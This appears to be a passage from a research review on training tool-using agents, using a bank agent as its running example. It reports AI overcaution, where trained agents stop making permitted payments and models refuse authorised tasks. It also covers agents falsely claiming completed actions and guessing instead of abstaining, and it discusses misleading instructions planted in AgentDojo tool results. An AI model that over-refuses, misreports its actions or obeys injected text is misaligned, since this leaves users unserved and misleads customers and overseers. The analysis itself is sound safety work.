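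| c | Threshold | Correct answer | Abstaining | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.73 | −0.44 | −1.60 |
| 3 | 75% | +0.67 | +0.07 | −1.70 |
| 9 | 90% | +0.61 | +0.38 | −1.73 |

The agent was right in five of the seven rollouts where it answered, or 71%. Training therefore discourages abstaining when the threshold is 50% and encourages it when the threshold is 75%. When errors carry no penalty, training discourages "I don't know" exactly as strongly as a wrong answer.

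### Do tests cause overconfidence?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at OpenAI, use the same arithmetic in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to explain why models confidently state falsehoods.

Their explanation starts with the first stage of training, when a model learns from general text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. A bank's internal rules may not appear in the text at all.

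Later training should correct this, but developers judge models by benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Giving the model a search tool does not remove the incentive to guess, because a guess can still score points when the search finds nothing useful. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in each question, so that a model can adjust to it.

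*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested this proposal on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 factual questions. It compared ordinary answers with a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers differ. The safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a leaderboard based on accuracy would rate the model as worse with the safeguard. With a one-point penalty for each error, the safeguard instead raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28.

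Stating the penalty made the models abstain more, but they still guessed too often. With a penalty of 3 or 9 and no safeguard, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. For the bank, this suggests that telling an agent the penalty for errors may not be enough to stop it from guessing, although newer models may respond better.

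Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject this whole explanation and argue that the cause is the architecture of language models, which continue text from statistical patterns and have no way to detect that they lack a fact. On this view, "I don't know" is just another pattern, and better rewards can reduce guessing but not eliminate it. They propose instead an external program that checks each claim against a database of facts and forces the model to abstain if the claim fails. In their tests, it let no false answers through.

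That result shows that an external check works when its database covers the question, but it does not show that rewards fail. The disagreement is about whether a model has any usable sign of which answers are likely to be wrong, which training experiments can test. If it has none, a penalty for errors could make it abstain more often, but not specifically on the questions it would get wrong.

Wei Xing argues in an essay for The Conversation that users want confident answers, and that a model needs extra computing power to work out whether it is sure enough to answer. This commercial objection applies more to consumer chatbots than to a bank that has to pay for its agent's mistakes.

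### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how ordinary reinforcement learning affects abstention. They trained four small models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems and rewarded correct answers. Each problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

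Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of the unanswerable problems in one test before training, but on only 8% afterwards. The other three models also abstained less after training.

The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, made, for example, by deleting a number needed to solve the problem. On these problems, only "I don't know" earned the reward. The same model then abstained on 85% of the unanswerable test problems. It also abstained on 99% of unanswerable factual questions, compared with 9% after ordinary training, even though all the training problems were mathematical.

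These gains came with a drop in accuracy from 90% to 85% on school-level problems and from 57% to 50% on one set of competition problems, though accuracy stayed at 72% on another. The smallest model hardly learned to abstain when trained on the 10% mix and needed a 30% mix.

Every question in the test that produced the 99% figure was unanswerable, so a model that always replied "I don't know" would have scored 100%. Shi and colleagues did not test whether the model still answered factual questions that have answers.

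Their reward also covers only part of what the bank needs. Models learned to notice missing information, which the bank's agent should do when a customer hasn't said which payment she means. But on solvable problems, a wrong answer and a needless "I don't know" both earned 0, so models had no reason to hold back a doubtful answer. The bank's agent should hold back when it finds two refund rules and can't tell which one applies.

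Still, this experiment adds to the evidence on invented tool calls. The successful remedies there relied on examples or preference pairs, whereas this experiment used reinforcement learning to teach models to decline, though the models had no tools.

### Scoring abstention between right and wrong

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, so c was 1. They trained two small models and tested them on four sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. For Llama-3.1-8B with documents, the averages were:

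| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Fine-tuning that included "I don't know" examples | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, same penalty for abstaining and errors | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| GRPO, abstaining scored between right and wrong | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward gave the most correct answers but never abstained. The three-level reward cut wrong answers by about two thirds compared with the untrained model, but the share of correct answers was 8 points lower than with the right-or-wrong reward.

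The model also partly learned when to abstain. When it answered, it was right 70% of the time, compared with 52% for the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward. Abstaining at random would not have raised that share. This is evidence against the strong claim that rewards cannot teach a model to recognise doubtful answers, but the model still got 30% of its answers wrong.

Training a model on examples of abstaining can have too little effect or too much. The fine-tuned model had learned from questions relabelled "I don't know" because the original model had failed them in all 256 attempts. With documents, this barely increased abstention. But when the same method was applied to Qwen2.5-7B without documents, the model abstained on 79% of questions and answered only 10% correctly.

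Choosing c before training also matters. If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses three, the three-level model in the table scores 44.4 − 3 × 18.8 = −12 points per hundred questions, while an agent that never answered would score 0. The model was trained for a 50% threshold, and about 70% of its answers are correct, which is below the 75% needed to break even under the higher penalty.

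A bank might want different confidence thresholds for questions about opening hours and questions about refunds. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains a model to follow a threshold stated in its instructions. An earlier method with the same aim failed to make the model behave differently at different thresholds.

### Scoring stated confidence

Another option is to train the model to report how sure it is and let software decide what to do. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and used the reward

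reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to measure the accuracy of probabilities. Five possible responses would earn:

| Answer | Stated confidence | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Right | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Wrong | 0.9 | −0.81 |

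A model gets the highest average reward by stating its actual chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, its average reward is 0.36 when it states 0.6, 0.27 when it states 0.9 and 0.20 when it claims certainty.

One might worry that a model would deliberately give wrong answers with zero confidence, since these carry no Brier penalty. But they also earn nothing. If the model states its true chance of being right, p, its expected reward is

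p − p × (1 − p) = p²

This rises with p, so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A logarithmic confidence score lacks this property. A model that honestly reports a 50% chance of being right would score about −0.19 on average, so it would score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 questions with supporting paragraphs. To vary the uncertainty, they removed one of the two necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. Accuracy was 62.1% with the combined reward and 63.0% with a reward for correctness alone. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 3 percentage points with the combined reward and 37 with the correctness reward alone.

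They also measured how often a model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one. The model trained only on correctness did so no more often than chance, while the model trained with the combined reward did so 69% of the time. This is further evidence that models have some usable but fairly weak sign of their own errors.

On six datasets unlike the training questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 21 points, compared with 46 for the model trained only on correctness and 40 for the untrained model. The bank therefore couldn't assume that 90% confidence meant 90% accuracy on a new topic. It would need to compare the agent's confidence with its accuracy on the bank's own questions, then set the confidence level below which software sends a case to staff. The bank could change that level without retraining the agent.

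A more recent method, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses a Brier score, but draws on the confidence a model expresses in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

### From answering questions to using tools

An agent that isn't sure of an answer can often look it up. Suppose the bank's agent has a 60% chance of being right about refunds from memory and a 95% chance after calling `search_policy`. Its expected rewards are:

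| c | Answer from memory | Abstain | Look up, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 3 | −0.60 | 0 | 0.80 |

The look-up is the best choice in both cases, but it beats the next-best option by only 0.35 when errors carry no penalty (c = 0), compared with 0.80 when the penalty is 3 (c = 3). If the reward also deducts 0.5 for the extra step, an agent trained with c = 0 scores higher by guessing, while one trained with c = 3 still scores higher by checking. An efficiency score like ToolRLA's could therefore encourage wrong advice unless errors are penalised.

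Most of the evidence on rewards for admitting uncertainty comes from question answering without tools, although some tests supplied documents. In *Mind the Tool Failures*, however, Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a tool-using agent with GRPO and a Brier score. The agent examines chest X-rays by calling several diagnostic models, which make mistakes on different images, and then gives the probability that a disease is present.

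The agent earns the Brier part of its reward only if at least one tool returned a valid result. It also gains 0.1 for being right when most of the tools it called are wrong, and loses 0.1 for being wrong when most are right. This teaches it to question its tools' answers instead of following the majority. Across two tasks and seven datasets, the agent's accuracy was on average 7.5% higher than that of the comparison methods.

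However, this agent always gives a probability and never abstains. The probability also describes the patient's condition, whereas the bank would need to know how likely its agent's advice is to be right.

The law firm's agent that Chan and colleagues trained is closer to what the bank needs, because it searched with tools and usually flagged questions that the contract could not answer. However, it could not change any records. No study described here has penalised an agent for wrong advice during training and then measured both its abstentions and its actions on live accounts.

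### False reports of completed actions

An agent can also mislead a customer about its own actions, for example by saying it has issued a refund when it has not. The rollout already contains the evidence needed to check such a claim, whereas checking an answer to a general question about refunds requires someone to establish the correct answer.

An outcome reward can fail in the same way as a right-or-wrong reward for answers. Suppose `send_money` is out of service. The payment fails in all eight rollouts, but the agent admits this in five and claims success in three. A program that checks only the account records gives all eight the same reward, so GRPO doesn't train the agent to admit the failure. If each false report carries a penalty, the honest rollouts have an advantage of +0.77 and the false ones −1.29, whatever the size of the penalty.

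A judge that reads only the reply is worse, because it may believe the false report and reward it.

Comparing the reply with the tool log makes the failure checkable. The log must come from the software that runs the tools, not from the agent's own account of what it did. For each reply, the checker would:

1. Find every claim about a completed action and turn it into a structured record, such as "payment, Northgate Plumbing, $400".
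2. Look for a matching call earlier in the same rollout.
3. Check that the call returned a result confirming the action, since a request alone does not prove that anything happened.
4. Compare the details, including the amount, the payee and the status.

For the bank, the results might look like this:

| The agent's claim | Tool log | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "I've sent $400 to Northgate Plumbing." | `send_money` for $400 to Northgate Plumbing, status "completed" | Supported |
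| Same | No `send_money` call | False |
| Same | `send_money` returned "payee not found" | False |
| Same | `send_money` returned "pending" | Overstated |
| "I've checked our refund rules." | No `search_policy` call | False |
| "I've passed this to a colleague, who will ring you today." | `escalate_to_human` succeeded, but the result gives no time | First part supported, second part unsupported |

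The comparison is exact once the claims are in structured form, but a language model would normally have to extract them from the reply, and it might miss an indirect claim such as "that's all sorted for you". The bank should therefore also check a sample of the replies that raise no flag, as with the keyword filter for investment advice.

For important actions, the bank could avoid the extraction step. Its software could write the confirmation from the payee, amount and status in the tool result, and show it separately from the agent's message. The customer would then have a reliable record of the payment even if the agent described it wrongly.

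A matching log entry proves only what the tool reported. If `send_money` returns "completed" but the payment fails later, the agent's statement that the payment went through matches the log but is untrue. The bank would have to compare the log with its account records to catch this. Training the agent would not fix it, because the fault is in the tool. The log also can't show whether the agent understood what it read. An agent can call `search_policy` and still misstate the refund rule it found.

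## Whether training reduces rule violations

Training on a checker's verdicts can make an agent break far fewer rules, but part of the improvement may come from the agent avoiding the tools the rules cover. The most detailed experiment is in *Policy-Verified Self-Training* by Min-Young Yu, who also led the work on NOMOS.

### Turning verdicts into training examples

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on AgentDojo, where an agent uses simulated tools for banking, travel and office work. In the tests, tool results contain misleading instructions to do something the user never asked for. AgentDojo has no internal policy, so they wrote a one-page policy for each setting and compiled it with NOMOS. Several rules forbid acting on a person, booking or file that the user didn't name.

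Such a checker normally blocks forbidden calls and then discards its verdicts. Yu used them for training:

1. The agent attempts each training task several times, with and without misleading instructions. This produced 2,351 rollouts.
2. The checker replays each rollout and marks every call it would have refused, using only the facts available at that point.
3. The model trains on 158 of its own rollouts that completed the task without a violation.
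4. The model then trains on 113 preference pairs. Both rollouts in a pair attempt the same task. The preferred one succeeds without a violation, and the rejected one stops right after the message containing the first forbidden call.

Suppose the bank's agent pays Harbour Holdings, a company that appears only in an old payment memo, and then correctly reports the new balance. The rejected rollout would end with the payment, so training would not discourage the accurate report that followed.

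Step 4 is DPO on rollouts collected in advance. Yu does define a reward that an online method could use:

reward = task success − λ × number of forbidden calls

Yu applied the checker-based reward only to finished rollouts and did not test online training. The results therefore show what a model can learn from a checker's verdicts, but not how well reinforcement learning would work with the same reward.

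### Did the checker make the difference?

Yu tested the agent on 23 user tasks kept out of training, each combined with every misleading instruction for its setting. Some other agents trained on the same preferred rollouts but with different rejected ones:

| Training | Rejected rollouts | Rollouts with a violation | Misleading instruction succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
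| Fine-tuning on successes | – | 30.8% | 5.4% | 35.4% |
| Fine-tuning on successes without violations | – | 28.8% | 5.5% | 40.2% |
| Same, plus preference pairs | Failures without a violation | 31.9% | 6.5% | 41.0% |
| Same, plus preference pairs | Any failures | 20.2% | 1.2% | 45.1% |
| Same, plus preference pairs | Rollouts in which the misleading instruction succeeded | 22.0% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| Same, plus preference pairs | Violations found by the checker | 10.3% | 0.5% | 39.9% |

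Preference optimisation alone did not reduce violations. When none of the rejected rollouts contained a violation, the agent broke a rule in 31.9% of test rollouts, slightly more than before the preference stage. When the rejected rollouts were arbitrary failures, about 55% of which contained a violation, the result was intermediate. The agent seems to have learned from the violations in the rejected rollouts.

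Having only 73 pairs doesn't explain the poor result of the control without violations. When Yu cut the checker's 113 pairs to 73, the agent broke a rule in 6.2% of rollouts. Even 28 pairs reduced the rate from 29.5% to 17.3%. These smaller sets each had a single training run, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Using the checker to filter the successful examples helped much less, because most successes contained no violation. Where a rejected rollout stopped may also matter. The violation rate was 9.2% when rejected rollouts stopped at the forbidden call and 16.9% when they stopped at a random message, although this difference could be due to chance.

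The same checker chose the training pairs and counted the violations in the test, so the 10.3% excludes anything the checker can't detect. The drop in how often misleading instructions succeeded is more independent evidence, because AgentDojo records this without the checker. However, Yu and colleagues wrote the travel and office policies with the goals of these instructions in mind, and the same goals appeared in training. The agent resisted an unfamiliar wording of the instructions about as well, with violations falling from 37.7% to 11.0%.

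A second model, Qwen3-4B, improved by a similar amount, from 37.3% to 10.2%. But it also completed fewer tasks, 38.0% instead of 48.6%.

### Do agents follow rules they didn't train on?

In another run, Yu trained an agent only on banking and travel tasks and tested it on office tasks, which have their own rules. Violations fell from 34.8% to 16.7%, almost as low as the 14.1% of an agent that had also trained on office tasks. The share of office tasks the agent completed rose from 34.8% to 42.9%.

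The office and travel settings share some tools and rule predicates, and most of the improvement came from the shared tools. Forbidden emails fell from 16.1% of rollouts to zero, and forbidden calendar events fell from 22.6% to 8.3%. But forbidden file deletions, which only the office tools allow, rose from 3.9% to 8.3%. The agent probably learned not to act on targets the user hadn't named. That habit would help with the bank's payee rule, but there is no reason to expect it to help with the $5,000 limit.

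Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, found that a habit of asking for confirmation also transfers only partly. They built a simulated office assistant in which every tool has a label for its effect, such as reading data or making a change the agent can't undo. Before training, Qwen3-4B made 94 irreversible changes without confirmation in 498 tasks. After supervised fine-tuning on correct rollouts and public examples of tool use, it made none.

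In an online shop with unfamiliar tools, the agent lost much of its habit of asking for confirmation. The researchers conclude that it had linked confirmation to particular tool names. They then added the effect labels to the tool descriptions and varied the names during training, but this helped only a little. If the bank adds an irreversible tool, it should include that tool in training instead of relying on what the agent learned from `send_money`.

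Kovalenko and Redchych also disagree with Yu about the value of bad examples. They continued training their fine-tuned model with DPO and two methods that directly make bad actions less likely. None of the three did better on unfamiliar tasks than a control given the same amount of additional fine-tuning.

One possible reason is that Kovalenko and Redchych's model had already imitated thousands of correct solutions and rarely broke a rule on familiar tasks, so it had little left to learn from bad examples. Yu's agent had learned only from its own successes and still broke a rule in 28.8% of rollouts. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because confirmation was still a problem in the online shop and bad examples didn't help there either. Another difference is that programs created most of the bad actions in Kovalenko and Redchych's pairs by altering correct rollouts, while Yu used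 the agent's own mistakes. Neither study tests which difference matters.

### Judgement or avoidance

To see how much of the improvement came from avoiding tools altogether, Yu counted forbidden and permitted calls separately:

| Tool | Forbidden calls per 100 rollouts | Permitted calls per 100 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Banking: send money | 91.1 → 0.0 | 24.4 → 2.2 |
| Travel: create calendar event | 21.4 → 0.0 | 16.7 → 0.0 |
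| Office: create calendar event | 25.8 → 8.6 | 3.2 → 0.0 |
| Office: create file (no rule applies) | 0.0 → 0.0 | 8.4 → 8.0 |

After training, the agent almost stopped making payments that the checker would allow. These include payments to anyone already in the account history, even when the request came from a misleading instruction, so some of the payments it stopped making were ones the user didn't want. The agent completed 40.0% of banking tasks both before and after training.

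The drawback of training was clearer in travel, where the share of completed tasks halved, from 33.3% to 16.7%. On the two test tasks that required a calendar event, the agent succeeded in 64.3% of attempts before training and in none afterwards. The average across all three settings does not show this loss because the agent improved on office tasks.

A more direct test used two versions of 41 situations. The same tool call had a permitted target in one version and a forbidden target in the other. Before training, the agent made the forbidden call in 56.1% of situations and the permitted call in 19.5%. After training, it made no forbidden calls and made the permitted call in 24.4%, so it hadn't simply become less willing to act. But all ten permitted calls were payments or emails. The agent booked no hotels and created no calendar events in either version, so it had apparently learned some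 judgement about payments and emails but avoided the other tools.

Some of these situations overlapped with the agent's training pairs, which could have made the test easier. The smaller Qwen3-4B had no such overlap, yet it also stopped making the forbidden calls and made more of the permitted ones.

Avoidance was complete on τ²-bench's airline tasks. Yu started with an agent that had learned from successful rollouts and then trained it on preference pairs labelled by a handwritten set of rules:

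| Airline agent | Passed | Changes per conversation | Changes that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.7% | 3.20 | 88.5% |
| After training on successes | 40.0% | 0.78 | 46.8% |
| After preference pairs based on the rules | 31.7% | 0 | None made |
| After preference pairs based on any failures | 30.0% | 0.40 | 41.7% |

The third agent made no database changes in 60 conversations, yet it passed more often than the untrained model. This is possible because the correct result in some τ²-bench tasks is to leave the database unchanged. An airline that looked only at pass rates and violations could have mistaken this agent for an improvement. The bank should also count the permitted changes its agent makes.

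Earlier training had included some of the test tasks, so the trained agents' pass rates may be too high. This overlap doesn't explain why the third agent stopped making changes.

### Why training needs permitted and forbidden uses of the same tool

Preference pairs can be consistent with more than one lesson. Suppose the bank wants its agent to learn to pay only companies the customer has named:

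| Preferred rollout | Rejected rollout | Fits "never pay" | Fits "pay only named companies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the balance | Pays Harbour Holdings | Yes | Yes |
| Pays Northgate Plumbing | Pays Harbour Holdings | No | Yes |

If all the pairs resemble the first row, training can fit them by making every `send_money` call less likely. The model can learn that the payee matters only from pairs like the second row.

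Yu's data had this problem because the rollouts without violations contained no uses of the banking payment tool. They did contain 81 uses of the file-creation tool, which no rule restricted, and the agent kept using that tool.

Including permitted uses of a tool in the training data does not guarantee that the agent learns when to use it. The travel rollouts contained 25 permitted calendar events, but the agent stopped creating them. Yu then rebuilt the pairs so that each tool had at most twice as many bad examples as permitted uses. This raised overall task completion to 43.9%, with 11.0% of rollouts breaking a rule, but the agent still completed none of the travel tasks that required a calendar event.

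Online training doesn't remove the problem. Li and Shi's airline agent was trained online and still failed to act. The bank should therefore check throughout training that its agent still makes permitted payments.

Avoidance also affects general-purpose models that haven't trained on a particular organisation's rules. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, created matched versions of 1,000 workflows. One version looks risky but is authorised, so the agent should complete it. Another looks routine but is unauthorised, so the agent should not carry it out. Results for five of the models were:

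| Model | Authorised tasks completed | Unauthorised tasks handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, "uncensored" version | 90.2% | 66.4% |

Kimi K3 was as safe as GPT-5.5 but completed twice as many authorised tasks, so that level of safety doesn't require avoiding as many tasks as GPT-5.5 did. The uncensored Qwen model completed 90.2% of the authorised tasks, which suggests that the standard version usually failed because of caution rather than lack of ability.

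The bank could build a similar test by giving its agent pairs of requests that differ only in whether the customer named the payee. A good agent would pay if the customer had named the payee and decline otherwise.

### Rewarding an agent for following a procedure

Elkoussy and Perez did use online reinforcement learning, with a reward based on their AgentLTL rules. The rule language has three parts:

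- **Statements about calls**, such as whether the agent called a tool, with which arguments and how often.
- **Temporal operators**, such as the G and F in the bank's escalation rule, which express order.
- **Quantifiers**, which apply a rule to every item in a list. For example, the bank could require that every account the agent pays from appears in an earlier `get_account` result.

Developers can also add their own yes-or-no tests. Each rule, or constraint, has a weight, and the score for a rollout is

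compliance = 1 − (weight of broken constraints / weight of all constraints)

Suppose the bank requires its agent to read the account before paying (weight 3), pay exactly once (weight 3) and send $400 to Northgate Plumbing (weight 1.5). AgentLTL gives these weights to constraints on order, number of calls and arguments stated in the request. An agent whose only mistake is reading the account after paying scores 1 − 3/7.5 = 0.6, while one whose only mistake is paying the wrong company scores 1 − 1.5/7.5 = 0.8, even though that mistake is much worse. The bank would need to choose weights that reflect the harm each violation could do.

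Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 300 short tasks, with 16 rollouts per task. The tools performed simple arithmetic and had neutral names such as `tool_a`. Each request spelled out a procedure, such as calling a tool repeatedly and adding up the results until the total reached 10. The compliance score made up half of the reward.

| Test | Average compliance score | Correct answers |
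|---|---|---|
| Familiar procedures, new values | 0.564 → 0.850 | 4.8% → 67.5% |
| Two kinds of procedure left out of training | 0.628 → 0.803 | 7.7% → 46.2% |
| Familiar procedures, new tool names | 0.647 → 0.772 | 23.1% → 61.5% |
| Full benchmark, with longer procedures | 0.562 → 0.775 | 13.4% → 57.2% |

On the procedures left out of training, accuracy rose by 38 percentage points and compliance by 17.5. That test had only 39 tasks, of which the agent answered 3 correctly before training and 18 after. Its average number of calls on the full benchmark fell from 50.5 to 9.1. The agent still solved none of the tasks that combined nested loops with branching.

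These gains show that the agent learned more than fixed sequences of tool names. But they don't show that the compliance score caused the improvement, because there was no comparison agent rewarded only for correct answers. Getting the right answer usually required following the procedure, so rewarding correct answers alone might also have improved compliance.

The tasks also involve no conflict between what the user wants and what the rules allow. The bank's agent must refuse to make a $6,000 payment itself even if the customer insists, and arithmetic procedures don't test that. Each rollout can also earn partial credit, so an average compliance score of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of rollouts obeyed every constraint.

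### Blocking calls that break a procedure

Elkoussy and Perez also tested seven larger models without training them, using the same constraints to block calls. In the milder version, the checker blocks a forbidden call and sends a warning, but lets the call through if the agent immediately repeats it unchanged. The stricter version ends the run after three violations of the same constraint. The average compliance scores were:

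| Model | No blocking | Block and warn | Block, then end the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Blocking with a warning helped five of the seven models, and the average across all seven rose from 0.76 to 0.85. The stricter version, which ends the run, lowered the scores of three models because the agent can't then correct its mistakes or finish the required steps. The bank would usually do better to return a clear error and let the agent ask for the missing confirmation.

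DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 0.27 from warnings, while the small trained model gained 0.21 on the same benchmark. This comparison is rough because the models differ, and Elkoussy and Perez did not test blocking on the trained model.

### Four studies compared

The studies below measure violations in different units, so we can't use their results to rank the methods. The control groups are more informative. Yu's controls isolate the effect of the checker's verdicts, and Li and Shi's control isolates the effect of penalties in online training. Liu's comparisons don't fully separate the effects of GRPO and the preference stage.

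| | *Policy-Verified Self-Training* | Elkoussy and Perez (AgentLTL) | Liu (ToolRLA) | Li and Shi (RLVP, TerminalBench test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Simulated banking, travel and office tools, with misleading instructions | Written procedures with arithmetic tools | Financial-advice assistant with private tools | Commands on a real computer system |
| Training method | Fine-tuning, then preference pairs chosen by a checker | GRPO with a compliance score in the reward | Fine-tuning, GRPO with a penalty, then preference pairs judged by compliance officers | GRPO with penalties for single actions |
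| Before and after | Rollouts with a violation: 37.2% → 10.3% | Compliance score on the full benchmark: 0.562 → 0.775 | Violation rate: 12.0% in the previous system, 0.8% after training | No figure before training; 0.66 violations per episode afterwards |
| Control group | Pairs without violations: 31.9%; pairs with any failures: 20.2% | No agent trained without the compliance score | GRPO with a pass/fail reward: 6.5% | Outcome reward only: 3.71 violations per episode |
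| Task cost | None on average, but travel success halved | None; correct answers rose from 13.4% to 57.2% | None overall; completion rose from 62% to 91%, with 1.5% over-refusal | 9.7% of tasks completed, compared with 12.2% for the control; within normal variation |
| Did the training checker also serve as the test? | Yes, but the benchmark separately recorded whether misleading instructions succeeded | Yes | Not stated | Apparently yes |

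## Keeping a rule in the prompt, in the weights or in a check outside the model

Suppose the bank lowers its escalation limit from $5,000 to $2,000, and the next morning a customer asks to pay a builder $3,000. The agent should now pass the case to a person. Whether it does depends on where the bank keeps the rule. The rule could be in the prompt, the instructions the agent reads in every conversation. It could be in the model's weights, put there by training. Or it could be in a check outside the model, such as a gate that can block `send_money`.

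| | Prompt | Weights | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the bank changes the limit | Edits one number | Changes the training tasks and reward, then retrains and retests | Edits one number in a program, or one sentence for a judging model |
| If the agent ignores the new limit | The $3,000 goes out | The $3,000 goes out | The call doesn't run, provided the check works |
| If the rule is ambiguous | The agent may interpret it differently each time | The agent tends towards the interpretation in its training | A program always applies the same interpretation, but a judging model may vary |

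### How well agents follow rules in a prompt

Recent models follow most rules in a prompt, but not every time. Kang and colleagues tested three models on 24 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the rules forbid. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 23 of them right in all four attempts, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each got 18.

To find out what makes rules hard to follow, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, generated artificial rule documents. They varied the size of the document and how deeply its conditions were nested. The bank's escalation rule has a depth of one, because it depends only on the amount. It would have a depth of two if the limit also depended on whether the customer had paid that company before. With the rules in the prompt, the success rates were:

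| Model | Tasks in the document | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3 | 83% | 79% | 68% |
| | 12 | 71% | 25% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 84% | 58% | 64% |
| | 12 | 47% | 3% | 0% |

Longer documents lowered Qwen3-32B's task success rate modestly when the rules were simple, but greatly when they were nested. This is not a compliance rate, and a task fails if any argument is wrong. The documents with 12 tasks also required 12 arguments per task. An agent that gets each argument right 98% of the time would complete 94% of tasks with three arguments but 78% of tasks with twelve, so part of the decline comes from the larger number of arguments.

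Stronger models follow nested rules more accurately. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents*, tested decision rules about pictures. When the nesting depth rose from two to six, accuracy fell from 72% to 13% for a small Qwen model, but only from 98% to 90% for Claude Sonnet 4. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain. Winston and colleagues also say that rules in a prompt become less reliable as they grow longer, but they did not measure this.

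A new rule in the prompt applies from the next conversation, but the agent may still not follow it. *Agent Skills Under Change* (2026) compared outdated and updated rules in 44 matched pairs of τ²-bench runs. With the updated rules, agents did better at avoiding forbidden actions in 27 pairs, worse in 3 and the same in 14. They still attempted a forbidden action in 16 of the 44 runs with updated rules. They avoided forbidden actions in the other 28 runs, but completed the task in only 10 of those.

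### Training the rules into the weights

In 2024 OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, a way to teach safety rules to its reasoning models. A model first answered sample requests with these rules in its prompt, writing out its reasoning about the rules. OpenAI then removed the rules from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the best of these answers, including the reasoning, so that it learned to recall the rules without being shown them. During reinforcement learning, a judging model with access to the rules scored the model's further answers.

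Policy internalisation applies this idea to an organisation's own rules. One motive is to avoid having the model process the whole rule document with every request. Wang and colleagues estimate that commercial rule documents run from about 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, while a typical user request has 50 to 200.

Liu and colleagues replaced the document with a short identifier and fine-tuned two models on up to 30,000 worked examples. They also tried an extra stage beforehand, in which the model trained on paraphrases of the rules, questions about them and invented situations that required applying them. For documents with five tasks and a depth of three, the success rates were:

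| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None, with the rules in the prompt | 1% | 53% |
| 30,000 examples, without the rules in the prompt | 52% | 36% |
| Same, with the extra stage | 85% | 47% |

Internalisation greatly improved the model that could barely use the rules in its prompt, but the stronger model did better with the rules in its prompt than with them internalised. Internalisation also needed a lot of data. With 1,000 examples and the extra stage, Qwen3-32B succeeded only 16% of the time.

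Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B on a version of τ-bench in which a single complete request replaced the conversation. The model solved 27.0% of tasks with the rules in its prompt and 28.7% after the full training, when its input was about a third shorter. The percentages fit a test of 115 tasks, in which case the difference is two tasks.

Wang and colleagues added GRPO and found that it produced most of the improvement. A model without the rules may never find the right answer, which leaves GRPO nothing to reinforce. Their method, PolicyRollout, addresses this by generating half the rollouts in each group with the rules in the prompt and half without them. GRPO compares the rewards across the whole group, then trains the model to produce the better answers without the rules in its prompt.

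One test had 24 rules about 13 tools and required a single tool call at a time. The untrained model with the rules in its prompt scored 21.5%, compared with 54.5% after fine-tuning and 81.1% after the full method.

### Does a trained agent follow the new rule or the old one?

Wang and colleagues also changed the rules after training and put the new version in the prompt. Using GRPO with PolicyRollout, they found:

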